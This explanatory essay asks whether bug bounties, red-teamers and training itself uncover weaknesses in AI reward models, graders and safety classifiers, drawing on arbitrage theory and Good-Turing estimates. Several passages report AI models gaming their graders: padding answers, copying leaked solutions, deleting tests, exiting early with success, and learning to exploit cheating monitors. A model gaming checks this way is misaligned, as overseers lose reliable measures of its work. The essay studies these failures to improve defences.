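No programme from 2025 or 2026 appears to pay outsiders to find errors in a developer's own reward models or training graders, although private programmes may not publish their terms. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account controls. OpenAI may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. A reward model's preference for long answers would probably meet neither condition. Someone who exposed a private reward model might be paid for the leak, but not for finding scoring errors in it.

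In the nearest paid programme, participants study flaws they plant themselves. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) invites people to study reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended task. Participants publish a training environment with a faulty grader and get free training runs on a small model. The most innovative projects share at least $5,000 in computing credits. Prime Intellect's *prime environments PR guidelines* describe another bounty, which pays for building training environments but not for finding flaws in existing graders.

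A few outsiders have negotiated access to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations in November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to investigate whether training gives models an incentive to subvert controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as reward hacking.

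These pilots could reveal faulty graders, but they resemble hired testing more than a bounty. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that the access looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research has called for outside assessments of whole training runs, including the environments and reward signals.

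### How training finds a scoring error

Suppose a reward model gives every correct answer 0.5 plus 0.02 for each sentence. A model in training writes four correct answers to the same question, with three, four, five and six sentences. They score 0.56, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, for an average of 0.59. Training makes the two longer answers more likely and the two shorter ones less likely, so the next answers are slightly longer on average, and the process repeats.

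In a simple model of this process, each training step multiplies the probability of an answer by e^(ηr), where r is its score and η is the strength of the update, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If answer lengths follow a bell curve with variance v, and each sentence adds b to the score, the average length grows at each step by

ηbv

With η = 1, b = 0.02 and v = 4, the growth is 0.08 sentences per step, or eight sentences after 100 steps. The usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model would slow it and eventually stop it.

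The flaw gives the model in training an extra 0.02 in reward for every additional sentence in every answer, even though a bounty hunter would gain no money or reputation by reporting it.

Prime Intellect tested how quickly a model finds a hidden bonus during training. Its researchers asked a one-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and rewarded it for including a particular word. They ran 100 training steps for each word they tested.

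| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Training amplified even "Tuesday", which has nothing to do with ancient forests. Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits emerge slowly but are not safe to ignore. However, training can reinforce an exploit only after the model produces it. With 128 answers per step, an exploit that appears in one answer per million would take about 7,800 steps on average to appear once, and many training runs would end before then.

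According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, mainly because of a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Training also spread the goblin mentions to responses without that personality. User complaints and a safety researcher's observation prompted the first investigation, but OpenAI found the faulty reward only months later, after GPT-5.5 had started training. Outsiders could see the strange behaviour, but OpenAI needed its private training records to explain it.

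### Over-optimising a reward model

Exploiting a reward model's errors can make answers worse overall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model to represent people's true preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one.

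One method was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. Let d be the distance from the starting model, defined as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The true score R, measured from the starting model's average, was

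R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The true score is the distance multiplied by a rate of gain that falls as the distance grows. The constant α sets the initial rate, and β sets how quickly errors in the reward model reduce it. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score would see steady progress.

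Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it held in a later experiment up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. In related experiments, their optimised models wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. But the models dated from the GPT-3 era, and Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

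Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used to describe over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train directly on people's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the standard. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

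√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is large enough not to be the limit, increasing the data from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable improvement by only about 11%. Training further than the data support risks exploiting the reward model's errors instead of improving the answers.

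### Graders exploited in 2025 and 2026

Some developers have avoided learned reward models for this reason. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's explanation that it did not use one to train reasoning in its R1 models because large-scale training might exploit it. Automated tests are harder to fool with answers that only sound good, but they can also be exploited. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), known methods include deleting the tests, writing code that handles only the tested inputs, and exiting early with a success status.

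*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that some of its coding environments contained copies of the solution the model was supposed to write. In one early training run, the model used such copies in 12.33% of all attempts at one set of tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. An attempt that used a copy was therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't, so training strongly encouraged copying. The developers then removed the leaks they had identified.

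The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero on identical tasks. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to V3. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that V3 exploited the tasks at a rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero at a rate of 13.9%. This is a single pair of old models, so the size of the difference may not apply to others.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, to see how much their behaviour depended on beliefs about what a grader wanted. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page summarises the finding as an increase in reward-seeking.

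*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks than earlier ones. Better graders could explain this, but Apollo Research suggests that models may just be getting better at doing what they believe their graders reward.

Developers can add a monitor that detects cheating and lowers the score, but the model can learn to exploit the monitor's errors too. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor that works early in training may miss cheating later. They instead confine what a model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models, this also prevented some cheating that the monitor missed.

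### What training misses and what people miss

Training is good at finding small scoring errors that affect many answers, and these errors count most when coverage is weighted by training pressure. But training can find only errors that the model's own attempts reach. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* provides some evidence of this limit. After its researchers trained two models on examples of exploits, both found about 35% of new kinds of exploit when told to look for them. Without that instruction, one model still exploited about 25% of cases, but the other exploited fewer than 5%. The second model could evidently find many exploits that it seldom tried.

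An easy exploit can also hide others. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker named Brumley described training models to find software flaws. If every crash earns the same reward, a model can keep triggering the easiest flaw without learning to look for the rest. The same probably happens with reward models, because once padding answers reliably raises the score, training is less likely to reinforce a different exploit.

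Training probably also hides some of the answers that a reward model scores too low. For example, if a reward model penalises admitting uncertainty, a model trained with it would learn to stop admitting it, and the developer would then see few examples of the reward model's error. This is an inference from the scores Fein and colleagues reported, since they did not train a model on those scores.

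People can test answers that a model in training would hardly ever write. Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000 each, as a reply to a question about the greatest thing ever. The models gave low scores to words for some groups of people, including "Jews" and "Black people". A model trained to answer that question would soon settle on words such as "love" and rarely try the rest of the vocabulary. The low scores could still matter if a developer used the same reward model to filter training data.

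People are more likely to miss small, dull errors, such as an extra 0.02 of reward per sentence, even when they can see the scores. They may also miss exploits that emerge only after thousands of training steps. Both points are inferences from payoffs and separate experiments. To measure the difference, researchers would have to search the same reward model with both people and a training run, then compare the weaknesses each found.

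People can report the flaws they find in a reward model, whereas a training run that exploits a flaw just produces a higher score. The LessWrong post *RLVR that rewards red teaming the training environment* proposes rewarding models for reporting flaws in their own graders. A commenter objects that this may only move the problem, because something would have to grade the reports and a model could learn to exploit that grader too.

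## Whether outside searchers correct evaluators as arbitrage corrects prices

When the same bond sells at two prices, arbitrageurs buy the cheap one and sell the expensive one. Their trades push the two prices together until the gap is gone. Like the trader in the money pump, they profit from an inconsistency, but they also remove it. If jailbreakers and bounty hunters did the same for AI evaluators, developers could leave the search to them and expect weaknesses to disappear over time. That conclusion needs five premises:

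1. Each weakness yields somebody a gain.
2. Larger weaknesses yield larger gains.
3. Exploiting a weakness exposes it.
4. Exposure leads to repair.
5. Repair removes the weakness and not just the instance that exposed it.

All five premises have to hold for a weakness to disappear in this way. If each premise held for 80% of the weaknesses that satisfied the earlier ones, only about 33% of all weaknesses (0.8^5) would disappear.

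### Who gains from a weakness

Anyone who notices a mispriced bond can profit from it, but someone who finds a weakness in an evaluator gains only if somebody wants what it lets through, or if a sponsor or an audience rewards the discovery. Anthropic's bounties paid nothing for finding wrongful blocks, and no current programme appears to pay outsiders for finding errors in a developer's own reward models. Curious people do look at some weaknesses without being paid, but few would spend a week showing that a reward model slightly overrates long answers.

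Searchers' rewards are also only loosely tied to the size of the flaws they find. An arbitrageur earns twice as much from a price gap of $10 as from a gap of $5. Google's bounty hunters responded strongly to higher prizes in the top tier, but hardly more for severe flaws than for flaws in general. Anthropic pays more for jailbreaks that work on more questions, so rewards match the size of flaws better within the few subjects its bounties cover.

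A model in training comes closest to satisfying both premises. Any scoring error its answers trigger can raise its reward, and a larger error more strongly reinforces the answers that exploit it. But training can exploit a weakness thoroughly without exposing it, because the only visible result may be a higher score.

### Exposure and repair

People who profit from using a weakness usually want to keep it secret, like the Discord users who asked others not to post jailbreaks on public sites. A bounty gets around this by paying for disclosure. Wang and colleagues also describe exploit brokers, who buy software flaws and may resell them to people who want to use them. A broker's price depends on what the flaw is worth to an attacker, so it resembles an arbitrage profit more than a bounty does. But the attacker wants the flaw to keep working, so the sale gives nobody a reason to repair it.

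Some weaknesses go unnoticed even while people are exploiting them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety classifier that the Chinese company Sangfor sells to businesses. The paper compares Sangfor's method of updating the classifier with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains a classifier when it detects unusual inputs. AdaptiveGuard detected nothing unusual in two of the six new threats in the study. Both were kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, so their form did not resemble an attack.

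Fixing a weakness takes time even after someone exposes it. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours to deal with one new threat and could handle three or four a month. An automated system now writes the training examples and retrains the classifier in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. It dealt with 14 of the 15 threats that arose between April and June 2026. The exception was an attack in a language for which the system's models wrote poor training examples. Staff still have to confirm each threat and supply at least 30 examples of it.

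Speed doesn't help when the developer cannot change the system, as with downloaded copies of gpt-oss-20b, or when nobody changes it. For example, DEF CON's reviewers dealt with OLMo's false legal advice by editing the model's documentation.

### A price set by the sponsor

Bounties differ from arbitrage mainly in where the money comes from. An arbitrageur profits from the mispricing itself, so nobody has to anticipate it or offer a reward for finding it. A bounty comes from a sponsor, who sets the amount. Google, for example, publishes a table of maximum rewards for different types and tiers of flaw, and its reviewers decide the final amount.

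Arbitrage can correct errors that nobody expected, but a bounty draws paid searchers to unexpected errors only if its terms are broad enough to cover them. Suppose a classifier reliably passes dangerous advice about combining veterinary medicines, but the sponsor's list of eligible topics covers only weapons. Someone who reports this weakness earns nothing, however many people it could hurt. The sponsor may have left the topic out because nobody at the company had thought of it, in which case the company especially needs an outsider to find the weakness.

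Trading also moves a price by itself, because each purchase of the cheap bond pushes its price up, whether or not anyone at the exchange knows why. But reports of a missed harm, however many there are, change nothing until somebody retrains the evaluator or alters the system around it.

### How far repairs generalise

Retraining on a few reported jailbreaks can stop many similar ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six jailbreak strategies. They took one successful example of each strategy and had a language model make 1,000 attempts to write similar examples with other harmful requests. They then retrained a classifier that screened the inputs of three chat models.

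The success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of the strategies, which the classifier had not seen in training, it fell by a factor of more than 15. The average success rate across both kinds of test was about 1.3% with the generated examples and 12% without them. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

These results support the fifth premise, but only for close relatives of a known attack. Peng and colleagues had seen an example of every strategy they tested, and they chose the altered versions themselves. An attacker who studied the repaired classifier might find a different strategy. The models are also old.

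Ming and colleagues followed Sangfor's classifier, a working product, through six rounds of repair, each aimed at one threat. They scored every version on all six threats using F1, which falls with both missed harms and wrongful blocks and is 100 for a perfect classifier.

| Threat, in order of repair | Original classifier | Just before its own repair | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jailbreak technique | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
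| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Second jailbreak technique | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Third jailbreak technique | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

For the last five threats, repairs aimed at other threats had raised the classifier's score by about 7 points on average, and the threat's own repair then raised it by about 36. Repairs generalised within each kind of threat. The final classifier scored between 92 and 97 on reproductions of published attacks that used the three jailbreak techniques, although none were in its training data. Earlier repairs also lasted, because in each round Sangfor retrained the classifier on the examples from all previous rounds.

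A repair can therefore remove most of one weakness while doing little about the others. If nobody reports a weakness, a developer can't count on repairs to other weaknesses to fix it.

One of Sangfor's repairs mainly corrected wrongful blocks. The original classifier caught 97% of harmful requests that used the second jailbreak technique, but it blocked 67% of harmless requests written in the same form. The repair cut that rate to under 2%. A bounty that paid only for missed harms would have given searchers little reason to report this problem.

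Repairs can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods that change a model's internal activity to make it refuse harmful requests. For each harmful request that a model had answered, the benchmark includes 19 generated harmful variants and 10 generated harmless requests that share its structure or key words. One method raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of the harmful requests from 31.2% to 81.5%, but reduced the share of similar harmless requests that the model answered from 97.1% to 70.8%. The repaired model's score on MMLU, a general exam-style test, fell by only 0.07 percentage points, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage.

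Another method had a milder trade-off. It brought the refusal rate on harmful requests to 92.5% in Qwen2.5 3B while the model still answered 94.2% of harmless ones, although its MMLU score fell by almost 5 points. These were small models, and the repairs changed the models' own refusals rather than a separate classifier. Still, Canesse and colleagues show how repairing a missed harm that earns a bounty can lead to wrongful blocks, which searchers earn nothing for reporting.

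Even software repairs sometimes stop only the reported instance. *P2Patch* (2026) tested automated repairs by searching for new ways to exploit the same flaw after a patch had passed its initial check. In two runs out of five, the search found one. Four runs were still finding new ways around the patches when they reached the four-round limit. Developers of evaluators could use the same procedure and count a repair as finished only after somebody has tried to get around it.

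### Why real arbitrageurs leave some mispricings alone

Markets don't correct every error either. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of identical contracts for German government bonds that trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If the prices meet, the profit is 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there immediately demands another 5,000 marks. An arbitrageur without the cash has to close the trade at a loss, even though the potential profit from a new trade has doubled.

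The problem is worse when arbitrageurs manage other people's money. Investors often don't understand the strategy, so they judge it by recent results. After a loss they may decide that the arbitrageur is incompetent and withdraw their money, even though the expected profit has risen. Shleifer and Vishny model the price of an asset as

p = V − S + F

where V is its true value, S the effect of overly pessimistic traders and F the amount that arbitrageurs invest. With V = 1, S = 0.3 and F = 0.2, the price is 0.90. Suppose that pessimism then increases to S = 0.4. If the arbitrageurs could keep 0.2 invested, the price would be 0.80. In one of the paper's examples, trading losses and withdrawals leave them with only about 0.164, and the price falls to about 0.764. They end up holding less of the asset than before, although it has become a better bargain.

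Fear of such losses also affects which markets arbitrageurs enter. Shleifer and Vishny observe that professional arbitrage is concentrated in bonds and currencies, where traders can often establish that a price is wrong and profit quickly. Errors in share prices are harder to identify and can take years to disappear. Buying shares that were cheap relative to measures such as company assets beat the market over one year only about 60% of the time, although the odds were much better over five years. A fund manager whose investors check the results every year may avoid this strategy.

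Searchers face similar limits on money, risk and time. Suppose a search succeeds once per 200 hours of work on average and pays $20,000, or $100 an hour. Someone who works 160 hours a month still has about a 45% chance of finding nothing in the first month, and a 20% chance of finding nothing in two. A person with one month's savings may choose ordinary contract work at $50 an hour instead. The searcher's decision rule compares only averages, so it doesn't account for the risk of running out of money before finding anything.

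Searchers funded by others may have the same problem as fund managers. An employer who sees three months without a find can't easily tell whether the red-teamer is unskilled, the evaluator is strong or the search is slow. The red-teamer can protect their reputation by moving to a target that gives quicker results. A jailbreak that a judge can confirm in a minute is like a bond with a clear value. A claim that a classifier treats two groups differently is more like an underpriced share, because establishing it may take hundreds of conversations and a reviewer may still disagree.

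An arbitrageur who has bet against a mispricing loses money if it gets worse. Outside searchers face no close counterpart to this risk, because they lose nothing when a weakness gets worse, and it usually becomes easier to find. Searchers are more likely to leave after a long run of failures, which may happen when weaknesses are rare or hard to demonstrate.

The market comparison therefore suggests that searchers will correct errors that are clear, quick to confirm and well rewarded, and will leave others for a long time. Shleifer and Vishny add that investors act slowly even on anomalies that researchers have published, especially when the profits are uncertain. The bias toward long answers in reward models has also persisted for years after researchers noticed it.

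### What a long record of finds can show

After several years of a bounty, most new reports may repeat old ones. Statisticians have a simple way to estimate the chance that the next report will be of a new kind, called the Good-Turing estimate:

chance of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once and n is the total number of reports. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why the estimator works. If we remove each report from the record in turn, the remaining reports lack its kind exactly when that kind appeared only once. The share of reports that would have been new to the rest of the record is therefore f₁/n.

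Software testers use the estimate for fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) gives the example of an image-processing program that had run on 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours. The inputs had followed 4,944 different paths through the code, and 447 of these paths had come up only once. The estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 447/63,600,000, or 7 in a million.

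That tiny chance did not mean that the test was nearly complete. A related formula estimates the total number of kinds as

total ≈ S + f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of kinds found so far and f₂ is the number that have appeared exactly twice. With f₂ = 70, the total comes to about 6,371 paths, so the test had found only 77.6% of them. Each of the missing paths was so rare that even 1,400 of them together made little difference to the next input.

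Bounties have a more serious problem. Suppose an evaluator has 100 weaknesses and its developer pays for 20 of them. Searchers send 200 reports, which cover all 20 paid weaknesses and nothing else, and 4 of the 20 appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate is

4 / 200 = 2%

Searchers have missed 80 weaknesses, even though the search looks almost finished. The formula for the total also gives too low an estimate. If another 4 weaknesses appear exactly twice, the result is 20 + 16/8 = 22 weaknesses, which implies 91% coverage when the true figure is 20%.

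To see why, let p_i be the chance that the next report concerns weakness i. The Good-Turing formula estimates

M = Σ p_i, summed over the weaknesses that nobody has reported

These chances depend on where people search as well as on what is wrong with the evaluator. If nobody looks for the 80 unpaid weaknesses, each has p_i = 0, so their sum is zero. The estimate correctly indicates that the next report under the same prizes will probably repeat an old one, but it doesn't measure how many weaknesses lie outside the search. If ordinary use triggered all 100 weaknesses equally often, there would be an 80% chance that the next failure came from a weakness the bounty had missed.

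*STADS* has the same restriction for software, since its estimates apply only to inputs the testing tool can generate. Prizes restrict human searchers similarly, but less strictly, because people sometimes look where no one pays them to.

The formula also assumes that reports are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which bounty reports are not. Google's higher prizes changed what people looked for, so an estimate based on the earlier reports could have been badly wrong. When people reuse a method, near-identical entries like those in Gray Swan's contest also increase n without adding new kinds, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

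Searchers also learn from what they find. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studied testing tools that use earlier results to choose new inputs. With these tools, the chance of discovering a particular error rises over time, and estimates designed for undirected testing substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who relied on those estimates might stop after a small fraction of the testing needed to reach the intended level of safety.

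Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, treat the problem as unsolved. They plan to test a suggestion that the estimates become reliable when the number of kinds seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. Even if the suggestion holds for software tools, the estimates won't reveal weaknesses that searchers have no reason to look for.

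A developer can get more from the method by applying it to a random sample of a classifier's traffic instead. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses Good-Turing to estimate how much of a machine-learning system's use falls under conditions it has met too rarely to handle reliably. A similar estimate for the classifier would apply to the requests people actually send, whether or not a bounty covers them. It would still reveal little about carefully built jailbreaks, which hardly ever appear in ordinary traffic.

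The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that when red teaming finds no risks, this does not show that risks are low, because bugs often escape detection, especially when red teams have limited access or resources. The results also depend on the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. A long bounty record is strong evidence only about the kinds of weakness that skilled people were paid to find.

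### Breadth, variety and the worst weaknesses

A defender of bounties can reply that sponsors are free to change what they pay for. Gray Swan paid each participant for at most one success per model and scenario, and OpenAI's contest on gpt-oss-20b gave points for novelty. Rewarding novelty is the best answer to the objection that sponsors can't price weaknesses they haven't thought of, because the sponsor only has to recognise a weakness's importance after someone finds it.

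Outside searchers are not guaranteed to look for a wide range of weaknesses. DEF CON's organisers accepted many kinds of failure, but most participants still tried to extract harmful text. A sponsor will also not pay for an unfamiliar find if they fail to see why it matters. If searchers are assigned areas, as in Google DeepMind's programme, they don't have to choose neglected ones themselves, but somebody still has to list those areas.

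Searchers also differ, so the 80 unpaid weaknesses in the example would probably not all stay untouched. A lawyer, a chemist and a bored teenager will try different things even under the same prizes. A developer can use such differences to check a bounty's coverage. Suppose the bounty has found 20 weaknesses, and a separate group hired to search widely finds 15, of which 3 are already known. If the two groups searched independently, the total is roughly

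20 × 15 / 3 = 100

Only 3 of the 15 weaknesses that the hired group found are on the bounty's list, which suggests that the list covers about a fifth of the total. If both groups have the same search habits, their finds will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. The estimate will be too high if the developer sends the hired group only to areas that the bounty neglects.

The defender's most persuasive argument is that a developer may not need to find every weakness. Suppose that each of the 20 weaknesses that earn a payment would do 36 units of harm, and each of the other 80 would do 1. Finding those 20 would cover 720 of the 800 units of harm, or 90%, but only 20% of the weaknesses. A developer worried about biological weapons could reasonably prefer this to a search that finds 60 minor faults.

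The argument depends on the sponsor's estimates of harm. If each weakness the bounty doesn't pay for would actually do 9 units of harm, the same search covers only 720 of 1,440 units, or 50%. A sponsor is most likely to underestimate the harm from problems it knows little about, and its bounty will bring in few reports that could correct the mistake.

How soon searchers find a weakness also matters. Peng and colleagues argue that quick repair works best when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer then has time to respond. They consider it inadequate on its own where a single output could directly cause great harm. A market can tolerate a bond that is mispriced for a few days, but one failure in a classifier that guards against mass casualties may cause harm that no later repair can undo. For the worst weaknesses, a bounty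 has to attract a capable searcher, and the developer has to finish the repair, before an attacker succeeds.
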